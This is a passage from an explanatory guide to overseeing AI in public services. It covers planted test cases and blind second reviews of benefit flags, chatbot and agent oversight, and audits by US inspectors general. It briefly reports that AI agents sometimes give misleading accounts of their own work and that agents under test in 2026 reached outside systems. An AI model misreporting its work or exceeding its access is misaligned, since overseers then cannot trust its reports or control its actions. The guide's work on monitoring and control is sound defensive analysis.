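Suppose managers told the reviewers to give applicants the benefit of the doubt. With the same ability, they might reverse 60% of wrong flags but also about 19% of right ones. Wrongful refusals would fall from 140 to 80, while wrongful payments would rise from 40 to about 154. The office may prefer that result, but its reviewers would be no better at telling wrong flags from right ones. To improve at that, they would need training, more time or better evidence.

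Other fields have planted tests for years. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that US laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's public crime laboratory planted test cases in its own workload. From September 2015 to the end of 2018, its quality division submitted 973 test cases. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests, some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer and others because the case numbers were consecutive. A benefits office could make similar mistakes, such as planting an application on an outdated form.

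The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory, which could mean that the work was excellent or that the tests were easy. The programme still exposed weak procedures. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added another check.

The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session that they knew was a study, they missed 12%.

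Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how rare cancer was in the normal workflow, where about 1% of cases had it, compared with half in the session. The two settings also differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments support this explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did. The effect should be milder at the benefits office, where one flag in five is wrong, but it could grow if the model improved and wrong flags became rarer. Planted errors should therefore be about as common as real ones, or few enough not to change the overall share of errors.

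Even a hidden test can overestimate how well reviewers perform. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared airport screeners' results on projected images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests, but on average screeners caught a larger share of the images than of the real items. The images were therefore useful for comparing screeners and tracking changes over time, but not for estimating how many real weapons get through.

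The benefits office has a similar problem, because it can plant only errors that somebody has already found, and those are probably easier to find than the rest. It can reduce this bias by having senior caseworkers decide a random set of flagged applications from scratch, then planting the wrong flags they find.

### How many planted cases are enough

Suppose the office plants 50 wrong flags over six months and reviewers catch 15. The estimated detection rate is 30%. Because of chance, the 95% range is wide, about 19% to 44%, so the reviewers might be missing from 112 to 162 of the month's 200 wrong flags. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many cases. If reviewers caught 60 of 200 planted flags, the range would be about 24% to 37%.

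The same caution applies to f, the share of correct flags that reviewers wrongly reverse. If reviewers reversed none of 50 planted correct flags, f could still be as high as 7%, or 56 people a month.

Planting 50 flags of each kind over six months adds about 17 files a month. At 20 minutes each, they would take less than six of the 27 hours that the three reviewers have left after checking every real flag. The office would have to do fewer second reviews to free up that time.

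These numbers are enough to judge the team but not individual reviewers, each of whom would see about 17 planted errors in six months. Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. About 100 images per screener gave the minimum reliability for a first indication, such as dividing screeners into stronger and weaker groups. When results have consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend higher reliability, which took an average of 214 images. The exact numbers won't carry over from X-rays to benefits files, but at the office's rate, even 100 planted errors per reviewer would take three years.

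### Having a second reviewer judge blind

An agency can measure how reviewers perform on real errors, rather than planted ones, by having a second reviewer decide a random sample of finished cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include both accepted and reversed flags, so that it can reveal wrong flags the first reviewer accepted as well as correct flags they reversed.

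Suppose reviewers accepted 900 flags last month and reversed 100. The second reviewer checks 90 accepted flags and finds 14 wrong, then checks 50 reversed flags and finds that 30 deserved reversal. Scaling these results to the whole month gives 140 wrong flags that reviewers missed and 60 that they caught, so d is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Reviewers also wrongly reversed 40 of 800 correct flags, so f is 5%. This check takes about 47 hours, which the office could spread over several months.

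The second reviewer can be wrong too. When a second firearms examiner at the Houston laboratory worked without seeing the first examiner's conclusions, the two had to discuss their differences in 8 of 40 cases, and they reached agreement each time. The benefits office should also settle each disagreement before counting it as an error. Some of the second reviewers should come from outside the team, because close colleagues may misread a rule in the same way.

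### What appeals can and can't show

Counting appeals costs nothing extra, and appeals can uncover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. But they are a poor basis for a detection rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not appeal because they don't know how or fear that appealing will count against them. Someone the office wrongly paid has no reason to appeal, so appeals provide no information about f.

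Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 200 wrong flags in a month, or 30%, and 28 of the 140 people who are wrongly refused win on appeal. If the office counted only those 28 as missed errors, it would calculate a detection rate of 60 out of 88, or 68%. Making appeals harder would raise the apparent rate further.

The office should study successful appeals for patterns, such as a type of payslip that the model misreads. It should also ask a sample of refused applicants who didn't appeal whether they knew they could.

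### The cases that reviewers never see

None of these checks covers the 9,000 applications that the model doesn't flag each month. The office could start by reading a random 1% of them, or 90 a month. If it found no errors in one month's sample, as many as 4% of that month's unflagged applications, or about 370 people, could still have been decided wrongly. If it found none in a full year of samples, that upper limit would fall to about 30 people a month.

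Rereading the file isn't always enough to find errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes the checks on SNAP, the main US food assistance programme. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and gather new information. The interviews matter because some errors don't show up in the file, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. But the sample contains only households that receive benefits, so it can't reveal wrongful refusals.

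Chohlas-Wood used these data to simulate a system in which AI flags possible errors for staff to check before payment. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using them with AI flags, and the combination kept its advantage under a wide range of assumptions. The main simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check. An agency should substitute its own correction rate before relying on the savings.

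The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also checks more than the flagged cases. It uses a model to look for possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department compares officials' decisions on the requests the model selects with their decisions on a random control group, and the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk. This is good evidence that the model beats random selection, but it can't show how often officials are wrong, because the comparison treats their decisions as correct.

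### How settings decide what reaches a reviewer

Some agencies send an output to a reviewer only when the AI seems uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a November study of AI assurance in public services, tested such a rule. The study used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task, for example with or without worked examples in the instructions. Their accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

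The review rule sent any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the set-up, this selected between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. In the default set-up, it selected 36.0% and caught many of the errors, since the remaining outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model was told to reason step by step, the rule selected 0.9% of outputs and left nearly all the errors unchecked.

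An agency could therefore lose most of its oversight because someone edited the model's instructions, even if its reviewers were excellent and its written rule had not changed. The reviewers' detection rate would not reveal this, since it covers only the cases they receive. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes planting flaws across all of an AI system's activity and measuring the share that neither automatic monitors nor people find. The benefits office could do this by planting unqualified applications among the 10,000 before the model reads them.

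Yorke's figures come from one model and one task. The 0.9% may also partly reflect how the study extracted the scores, because when the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point before its final answer. Yorke did not observe any reviewers' decisions or measure harm to the public. The experiment shows that the number of cases sent to reviewers can change greatly, but not how often this happens in real agencies.

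The study also gives reasons to avoid two shortcuts in measuring review. The first is using another AI model as the blind second reviewer to save time. Agreement between similar systems is weak evidence that either is right, because for 191 of Yorke's questions all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. The second is leaving disputed cases out of the figures, which can raise measured accuracy without changing any answers. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%.

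### What to watch after launch

Planted cases and blind reviews produce results slowly. Between them, the system monitor can watch measures that change sooner.

If the median review time per case falls from 20 minutes to six, reviewers have probably stopped reading whole files. A steady median is weaker evidence that they are still reading them, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

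A model's results can drift because applicants change or because the supplier alters the model. To tell these apart, the office can run the same 200 old applications through the model every month. If those results stay the same but the number of new flags jumps, the applicants have probably changed. Small differences may be normal for a language model. When Yorke ran an identical set-up five times, 5.4% of questions received a different label at least once. The office should repeat the test several times before launch to learn how much variation to expect.

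**Differences between groups.** Suppose 1,500 of the month's applicants have irregular earnings, and they receive 120 of the 200 wrong flags. The model then wrongly flags 8% of that group and about 1% of everyone else. Even if reviewers catch 30% of the wrong flags in each group, people with irregular earnings are still more than eight times as likely to be wrongly refused. The office therefore has to compare final outcomes between groups, as well as reviewers' detection rates.

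DWP checks its model in this way. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal assessment found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) calls the official who decides each case "the ultimate safeguard". That defence depends on how often officials correct the model's mistakes in each group. DWP also found that requests the model selected and an official then approved took a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. An agency should count such delays, since even a mistake that reviewers catch can leave someone without money for a day.

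How often to check depends on the number of cases. In recruitment, the ICO expects monthly bias reviews, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. For a small group, one month's figures may mostly reflect chance, so the office should combine several months of figures.

### Deciding in advance when to pause

Agencies mostly have to set their own limits. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave many of the measures and pass marks to agencies and suppliers. The UK documents mention pausing a system in guidance rather than binding rules, whereas the EU's AI Act will require agencies to suspend a high-risk system in some circumstances.

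One UK testing framework gives an example pass mark under which more than 80% of sampled outputs must be judged acceptable. The benefits office's model could pass easily if every application counts as an output, but it narrowly fails if only flags count.

The office might set these limits for itself, using results from its pilot:

| Measure | Investigate | Pause refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per flag | Below 15 minutes for a week | Below 10 minutes for two weeks |
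| Flags per month | Below 900 | Above 1,080, the most that three reviewers can check |
| Monthly run of 200 old applications | More changes than in the tests before launch | The supplier can't explain the changes |
| Planted wrong flags caught, out of 50 | 19 to 31 | 18 or fewer |
| Wrongful refusals by group | One group's rate is twice the average | The gap remains after a month's work to fix it |

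The limits for planted flags assume that the director requires reviewers to catch at least half of all wrong flags. If reviewers catch 18 or fewer of the planted flags, the whole 95% range is below half, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If they catch 32 or more, the whole range is above half. A count from 19 to 31 is inconclusive. The office could then plant more cases and, to protect applicants in the meantime, have a second person check every refusal until the result is clear.

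Under these limits, catching 15 of 50 requires an immediate pause. The system monitor should be able to order the pause without first persuading the model's owner. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long the fallback, such as manual decisions, will run while developers fix the fault.

### The ethics and burden of planted cases

Planting cases means briefly deceiving staff. Evans and colleagues had approval from the hospital's ethics board and written consent from all 14 radiologists, who knew about the study but not which mammograms belonged to it. A benefits office can similarly tell reviewers and their union that it plants cases, how many it plants, and what it does with the results. This may make reviewers more careful in general, which would not harm applicants.

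The ICO's toolkit lists a more aggressive option, "mystery shopping", in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This could show whether reviewers give in under pressure. It could also teach them to distrust the evidence in their files, so an office should try ordinary planted cases first.

A planted case must never affect a real person. Houston's laboratory stored its test fingerprints in a local database and kept DNA from test cases out of the national one. The benefits office would have to block letters and payments for planted applications and remove those applications from its statistics. It should change the names and other identifying details in any old file it reuses, and check that privacy law allows the reuse. It also needs someone to answer the phone if a reviewer calls the "applicant". In Houston, the quality division warned the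 police officers whose names it used, in case an analyst contacted them.

Making convincing test cases is skilled work. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. Houston's covered six laboratory sections and planted about 5% of their caseload, so the benefits office's 17 files a month should take far less staff time. The laboratory also gave analysts a gift card for correctly spotting a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. The analysts' explanations of their guesses helped the laboratory make later tests more realistic.

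Reviewers should be told how they did soon after the test. The airport rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, prohibit any warning before a projected image but require a message afterwards. They also require a named administrator and at least 12 months' storage of each screener's results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The benefits office shouldn't do this, because 17 planted errors per reviewer are too few to distinguish a careless official from an unlucky one. It can still discuss each missed case with the reviewer and ask what would have made the error easier to see.

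## Overseeing chatbots, drafting tools and AI agents

The benefits office's reviewers check each flag against a single file, which usually shows whether the model was right. Agencies now also use general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, which attempt almost any task described in a typed instruction (a prompt). Case-by-case review works poorly for these systems, for reasons that depend on the use.

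A chatbot answers the public immediately, with no official present. If it wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, that person may never apply, in which case no file will reach a reviewer.

A drafting tool writes summaries, letters or case notes for an official, who can read the text before using it. But the official has to read the source documents to be sure that a summary leaves out nothing important.

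An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, sending emails and updating a database. Suppose the benefits office has an agent confirm earnings with employers for the month's 1,000 flagged applicants, taking 30 steps for each. Approving all 30,000 steps at 30 seconds each would take 250 hours a month. Two full-time reviewers have only 240 hours a month for reviews after leave, training and meetings.

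### Saving time or checking the work

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use policing to argue that an agency can't have both the full time saving from these models and the full safety of human judgement.

They accept that human review can work for narrow systems, because the person and the system do different jobs. A risk tool returns a score, and developers have measured how often such scores are wrong. The officer weighs the score against circumstances the tool doesn't account for and doesn't need to repeat its calculation.

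A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find a mistake in the summary, a reviewer must either know the case well enough not to need a summary or do the reading that the tool was meant to save.

Asking the model to explain its summary doesn't help much, because it generates the explanation in the same way, and the explanation may not reflect what produced the summary. Relins and Birks also doubt that agencies can reserve careful checking for "high-stakes" uses. A summary of an incident report may seem routine, but a supervisor could later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection.

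### Spot checks, source links and narrower tasks

The argument assumes that checking an answer takes about as long as producing it. That is often true of summaries but not of every task. Finding the right payslip in a 200-page file might take ten minutes, while confirming that a tool has found it takes seconds.

Suppose reviewers at the benefits office spend 12 of their 20 minutes per flag reading the file, and a tool's summary of the file takes two minutes to read. Suppose also that 50 of the month's 1,000 summaries contain a mistake that would change the decision, with a false statement in 25 of them and an omission in the other 25.

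| What reviewers do | Hours saved a month | Serious mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the summary | 167 | 50 |
| Rely on it, but read a random tenth of the files in full | 147 | 45 |
| Follow links from each statement to its source, at 4 minutes per file | 100 | 25 |
| Read the documents themselves after the tool has sorted them, which saves 3 minutes per file | 50 | 0 |
| Read the summary and then the whole file | −33 | 0 |

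These figures are a best case because they assume that reviewers catch every mistake their method could reveal. They support Relins and Birks at the extremes, because the office can't save 167 hours and also catch all 50 mistakes, but there are useful choices in between.

**Spot checks** mainly measure the problem. The office would learn from them that about 5% of summaries are seriously wrong, which is a good reason to withdraw the tool, but 45 applicants would be left unprotected in the meantime. Spot checks suit work in which mistakes can easily be corrected later, such as minutes of an internal meeting.

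**Source links** help reviewers catch false statements but not omissions. A study of AI-written clinical notes, cited in the Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), found a fabrication rate of 1.5% and a 3.5% rate of leaving out relevant sentences. The researchers classed 44% of the fabrications and 17% of the omissions as major, so major errors of the two kinds occurred at similar rates, about 0.7% and 0.6%. Links can also create false confidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An office that relies on links should therefore record whether reviewers open them.

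**Limiting the task** comes closest to resolving the dilemma. If the tool only copies the net pay from each payslip, each payslip has one right answer. The office can then test the tool on 500 payslips, and a reviewer can check a figure at a glance.

Relins and Birks would object that a system built on a general-purpose model remains general-purpose "however narrow its packaged task appears", because the model's weaknesses carry over. They are right that a simple screen doesn't make a model predictable. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, changing the model's instructions was enough to remove nearly all human review. But their main point about accuracy, that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness, doesn't apply to a payslip figure, which does have one. The office can therefore measure this step, provided it repeats the test whenever the model or its instructions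 change. It should first consider their advice to use a purpose-built tool where a viable one exists.

Relins and Birks go further and want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can measure how they behave in particular policing tasks. The case for a pause is strong when a model's summary could affect someone's liberty or a child's safety, and much weaker when the model copies figures that an official can verify. But a pause may lead staff to use tools their employer hasn't approved.

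### A wrong summary in a UK council

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff in the summer of 2025. Participants said that British council employees secretly used ChatGPT and pasted confidential case notes into it. Some thought that slow approval of safe alternatives made this worse. An agency that bans a tool should therefore offer staff a safe alternative for the same work.

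One participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said the client might not have received the right care plan if the social worker hadn't noticed.

The participant told this story second-hand, and the study doesn't explain what the error was or how the social worker spotted it. The story shows that a seriously wrong summary can reach an official and that an official can catch it, but not how often either happens. If the social worker already knew the client, the case fits Relins and Birks's argument, because a colleague covering for her would have been less likely to notice the error.

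Lyu and colleagues also found that councils rarely discussed error rates or near misses when judging AI tools. A council that doesn't record a near miss can't warn other social workers about it. Staff would only need to fill in a short form with the tool, the prompt, the mistake and how they noticed it.

### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The US veterans' health service had the same gap on a much larger scale. In January 2026, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* warned that the service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

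Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) are allowed to use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' information. They enter clinical details with a prompt and can copy the result into a patient's record. The department can't measure how often they do this. For its June report, the VA Office of Inspector General examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes and 17 were for summarising.

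The department treats another tool, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. The tool listens to appointments and drafts the notes, and OMB's minimum practices apply to it. The chat tools were not classified as high-impact, although staff used them for similar work. Leaders compared them to search engines and emphasised each user's responsibility. The inspector general rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes something new rather than finding existing pages.

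The leaders could cite OMB's instruction to cut bureaucracy, but the same memorandum ties safeguards to the expected risk. The department could have avoided the inconsistency by classifying each use instead of each product.

An AI scribe's draft is arguably easier to check than a chat tool's summary of years of unfamiliar records. The clinician was in the room and can compare the scribe's draft with what they remember, at least if they read it that day, but they have no such memory to check the summary against.

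Nobody yet knows how much harm the chat tools have done. The inspector general searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. That result is weak evidence of safety, because the department cannot identify which records AI helped to write, and staff may report an incident without mentioning the tool. The report describes no case in which a patient was harmed.

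After the January warning, the department's patient safety centre gained a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. The department accepted the report's three recommendations, one of them only "in principle", and expects to carry them out by April 2027. In the meantime, staff could take the simpler step of labelling any note that AI drafted, so that investigators could find it later.

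The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents, then checked its output against the originals. This is sound practice, though they did not report how much time the tool saved.

### Chatbots at the US tax agency

People who oversee a chatbot depend on tests before release and records afterwards. Both were weak at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

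The audit covered a chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return, and the live chat with staff that it can transfer them to. The chatbot uses no generative AI and gives only answers that staff wrote in advance, so the IRS could have tested every route through it. The auditors tried 206 routes and found that 29 answers needed improvement, for instance because a link was broken. They also typed in 53 search terms, and the chatbot either didn't recognise or didn't adequately answer 44 of them. Some terms returned computer code.

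The performance data were also poor. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three. The reports for 2023 and 2024 contained 635,684 codes recording how chats had ended, but only 613,056 chats. Managers knew the totals didn't match but hadn't investigated. The IRS still made live chat permanent in June 2025 without assessing how well it worked.

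The chatbot also asked users whether its answers had helped and told them that the IRS was collecting their feedback to improve the service. Officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. The trade publication MeriTalk, citing the National Taxpayer Advocate's annual report to Congress, reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful. That figure presumably comes from other surveys, so at least part of the agency had evidence of a problem.

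TIGTA counted about 54% of live chats as unresolved, including those where people gave up before reaching anyone. The number who gave up rose from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024. The auditors warn that the data are too unreliable for precise totals, and these chats were with human staff, so they don't measure AI's accuracy. They do show that offering a human contact is not enough unless someone answers. The IRS agreed to all nine recommendations and said it had corrected the broken links and insufficient answers.

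A generative chatbot is harder to test because people can phrase a question in countless ways and it may answer the same question differently, so staff have to sample real conversations. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot has 6,000 conversations a month. Reading a random 200 at three minutes each would take ten hours. If ten contained a wrong answer, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% range of about 3% to 9%, or roughly 160 to 540 conversations a month. Staff should also read extra conversations about eligibility and deadlines, where a wrong answer can cost someone money.

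### Approving an agent's riskiest steps

Asking an official to approve everything an agent does can make oversight worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity identify this fatigue as a core weakness of such approvals.

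*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the effect and finds that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending fewer. Suppose 100 of the benefits agent's 30,000 monthly steps would cause harm, and 90 of those are among the 2,000 steps in which it emails an employer or changes an applicant's recorded earnings. Reviewers who must approve every step might catch only 20 of the 100 harmful ones. If they had to approve only those 2,000 steps, at two minutes each, they would need 67 hours and might catch 80% of the 90, or 72.

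The paper's result comes from a model, not from observing real reviewers, and the office's percentages are invented. The advantage also depends on knowing which steps are dangerous. The best candidates are steps that nobody can undo. For example, an email to an employer reveals that someone has applied for benefits, and stopping the agent afterwards cannot undo the disclosure. The Singapore paper describes a pattern that several agent platforms share, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, shows the relevant information and continues only after a person's recorded decision.

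Limits on what the agent can access protect applicants even when a reviewer is inattentive. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test reached outside systems are a reason to build such limits into accounts and networks as well as the agent's instructions. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released stricter guidance for governments and companies in May. The version published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), advises them never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

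Taken literally, this would keep the benefits agent away from applicants' earnings altogether. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* is less restrictive. It tells officials to consider an agent only when they have defined the intended outcomes, the limits of its decisions and who is accountable, and can test, monitor and manage the risks. The office would be wise to start with a task that doesn't involve applicants, such as scheduling reviewers' shifts, and see whether it can meet those conditions there.

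Human oversight also reduces what an agent saves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. This is the same dilemma as in the policing case. The agency should include the 67 hours in its business case from the start.

### What to set up for each type

If the benefits office did introduce all three systems, it could use these controls:

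| | Public chatbot | Drafting tool | Earnings agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted task** | Explains published rules; doesn't tell anyone whether they qualify | Sorts documents and copies figures; doesn't summarise evidence for a refusal | Asks employers to confirm earnings; doesn't decide claims |
| **Access** | Published guidance only | The open case, without the ability to change it | Assigned cases only; no access to payments or refusals |
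| **Approval** | The test lead approves each new version | An official checks each text before it enters the record | An official approves each email and each change to recorded earnings |
| **Log** | Each question, answer and model version | The prompt, the draft and the final text, with a label showing AI's part | Each action, as recorded by the email system and database |
| **Later sampling** | 200 conversations a month | Some cases reread in full | Some cases traced from first step to last |
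| **Human contact** | A staffed phone line, offered in every conversation | A named official on each letter | A number that applicants and employers can call |

The systems the agent acts on should produce its log, because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own work, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The office also needs a way to stop the agent quickly and a way to restore the earlier data. The Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a technical standard for agencies, calls for both.

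Sampling helps the public only if the office acts on what it finds. If staff find that the chatbot has been giving the wrong deadline, they should search the log for everyone who received that answer and contact those they can identify. Many users will have been anonymous, so the office should also publish a correction and accept late applications from people who relied on the chatbot.

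## Auditing oversight, and what audits in the United States have found

The people who set up a control are poorly placed to judge whether it works. At the benefits office, the head of the benefits division wants the model to succeed, and the director approved it. An auditor has no such stake. In the United States, the auditor may be an inspector general (a watchdog inside a federal agency who also reports to Congress), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or a state comptroller. Auditors usually can't order an agency to change anything, but they publish their findings and the agency's reply, and they may check later what the agency did.

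### How an auditor reaches a finding

An audit finding is an auditor's documented conclusion that practice falls short of a stated requirement. An audit of the benefits office might reach one like this:

1. **Requirement.** The office's procedure says reviewers must name the document and the rule behind each refusal.
2. **Evidence.** The auditor draws 60 of last month's refusals at random and reads the files.
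3. **Gap.** In 21 of the 60, the reviewer gave no reason.
4. **Cause.** All 21 date from a fortnight when two of the three reviewers were on leave.
5. **Recommendation.** When reviewers are away, the office should cut the number of flags to what the remaining staff can check.

A good recommendation depends on the auditor explaining the cause correctly. An auditor who found the gap but didn't look for its cause might have recommended more training, and the problem would have recurred the next time two reviewers took leave.

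Sampling has limits too. If all 60 files had contained a reason, up to 6% of the month's refusals could still have lacked one.

Vague requirements are hard to audit. OMB requires "suitable" oversight for high-impact AI, and an auditor would struggle to prove that a particular arrangement was unsuitable. OMB also requires an impact assessment, and its absence is much easier to prove because the auditor only has to check whether the document exists. This helps explain why audits report so many missing documents and so little about how well people review cases.

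It also discourages agencies from writing precise procedures, since an office can't break a procedure it doesn't have. Auditors can counter this by treating the lack of a procedure as a finding in itself.

### GAO's accountability framework

If the binding rules are thin, an auditor can use recognised good practice as the requirement. GAO published a framework for this in 2021. As Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told a congressional subcommittee, it covers the design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring of AI systems. Its 31 key practices fall under four principles:

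| Principle | Practices | What GAO looks for, for example | A question for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Clear goals, staff with the right skills, written specifications | Who can withdraw the model, and have they ever considered it? |
| Data | 8 | Records of where the data came from, checks for bias | Who approved the use of past refusals to train the model? |
| Performance | 9 | Tests against defined measures, of each component and of the whole system | Did anyone test the model together with the reviewers? |
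| Monitoring | 5 | Evidence that the system stays reliable and relevant over time | What has changed since launch, and who noticed? |

Because the framework starts with design, an auditor can use it on a project that has no users yet. At that point the benefits office should already have clear goals and a record of its data sources, even though there would be no decisions to examine.

The framework is weaker as a test of human review. One of the nine performance practices is to define procedures for human supervision, and the other 30 mostly concern the system and the organisation around it. An agency could do well on nearly all of them while giving its reviewers seven minutes per file. To assess oversight, an auditor would need to add questions about reviewers' time, authority and access to evidence.

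### Which records to ask for

When an auditor finds no sign of human review, there are three likely explanations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The agency may have no written rule requiring anyone to check the model's flags. Any checking then depends on the habits of the staff and may end when they leave, so the agency has to make checking a duty.

An agency may have a rule without a procedure. Its policy requires a person to review every refusal but doesn't specify what they should read, how long they should have or when they should overturn a flag. One reviewer could open every file and another none, and both would be following the policy. To fix this, the agency has to write instructions.

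An agency may instead have **a procedure without proof of use**, with clear instructions but no record that anyone followed them. The agency has to start keeping records, and until it has some, the auditor can watch reviewers at work.

These are the records to request, along with what it may mean if the agency can't produce them:

| Record | What it can show | What its absence suggests |
|---|---|---|
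| Policy saying who reviews which outputs | Somebody has a duty to review | No rule |
| Reviewers' instructions | What reviewers must read and when they should overturn a flag | A rule without a procedure |
| Signed and dated impact assessment | Someone considered possible harm before launch | Nobody considered it, or nobody wrote it down |
| Test report for the version now in use | The agency knew the model's error rate | An update may have replaced the version that the agency tested |
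| Contract terms on logs and updates | The agency can get the evidence it needs | The supplier may control the evidence |
| Certification and end date of a US federal pilot | The pilot qualifies for its exemption | The full minimum practices may apply |
| Training records and staff rota | Reviewers had preparation and time | They may have had neither |
| Log of decisions, reasons and times | Reviewers used the procedure | A procedure without proof of use |
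| Results from planted cases or blind second reviews | How many wrong flags reviewers catch | The agency doesn't know whether its review works |
| Notes of a stop drill | Staff can switch the system off safely | Nobody may have tried |

Auditors can learn as much from a record's dates as from its contents. An impact assessment signed a week after launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. If one reviewer entered reasons for 40 cases on the afternoon before the auditor arrived, the log is weak evidence that the reviewer considered those cases when deciding them.

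An auditor also has to consider whether the system is in development or in use. A model still in testing should have no log of real decisions, so a missing log is not evidence of poor oversight. The auditor should instead ask who approved the data and what result would stop the project.

### What documents can't prove

A missing document doesn't prove that anyone came to harm. The benefits office's reviewers might read every file carefully and keep poor notes. The office then can't defend its refusals on appeal, which is a serious problem, but most of them may still be right.

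A complete file doesn't prove that the review was good either. Suppose the reviewers again catch 30% of wrong flags and wrongly reverse 5% of right ones. The office then refuses 900 people a month, 140 of whom qualify. Every refusal could still have a signature, a reason and a record that the file was open for 20 minutes, so an auditor who checked only for those things would find nothing wrong.

To find the 140 wrong refusals, someone has to decide cases again, as in a blind second review. Reviewing a random sample of 60 refusals this way would take 20 hours and probably reveal about nine wrong ones. An audit with time for only one test of the review itself should use this one.

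The US audits described below relied mainly on policies, records, interviews and surveys. They are good evidence of whether agencies had rules and could show that they followed them, but much weaker evidence of how often reviewers were wrong.

### New York City: partial progress in three years

State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office audited New York City's AI governance for the period from January 2019 to November 2022. It sampled four agencies, responsible for children's services, policing, education and buildings. City & State (2023) reported that none of the four formally tracked the AI it used and was developing, though one kept detailed records. Nothing required that agency's later managers to continue the practice.

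The buildings department is an example of why such records matter. According to The Forum, the department allowed façade inspectors to use AI to find defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection it required. Inspectors didn't have to report whether they had used AI. If a tool regularly missed one kind of crack, the department couldn't have known which buildings to reinspect, and the next inspection might be five years away.

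City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that the city had since consolidated its technology offices. This was a fair point about responsibility, but City Hall was also predicting that central control would fix the problem. The comptroller's office later returned to check whether it had.

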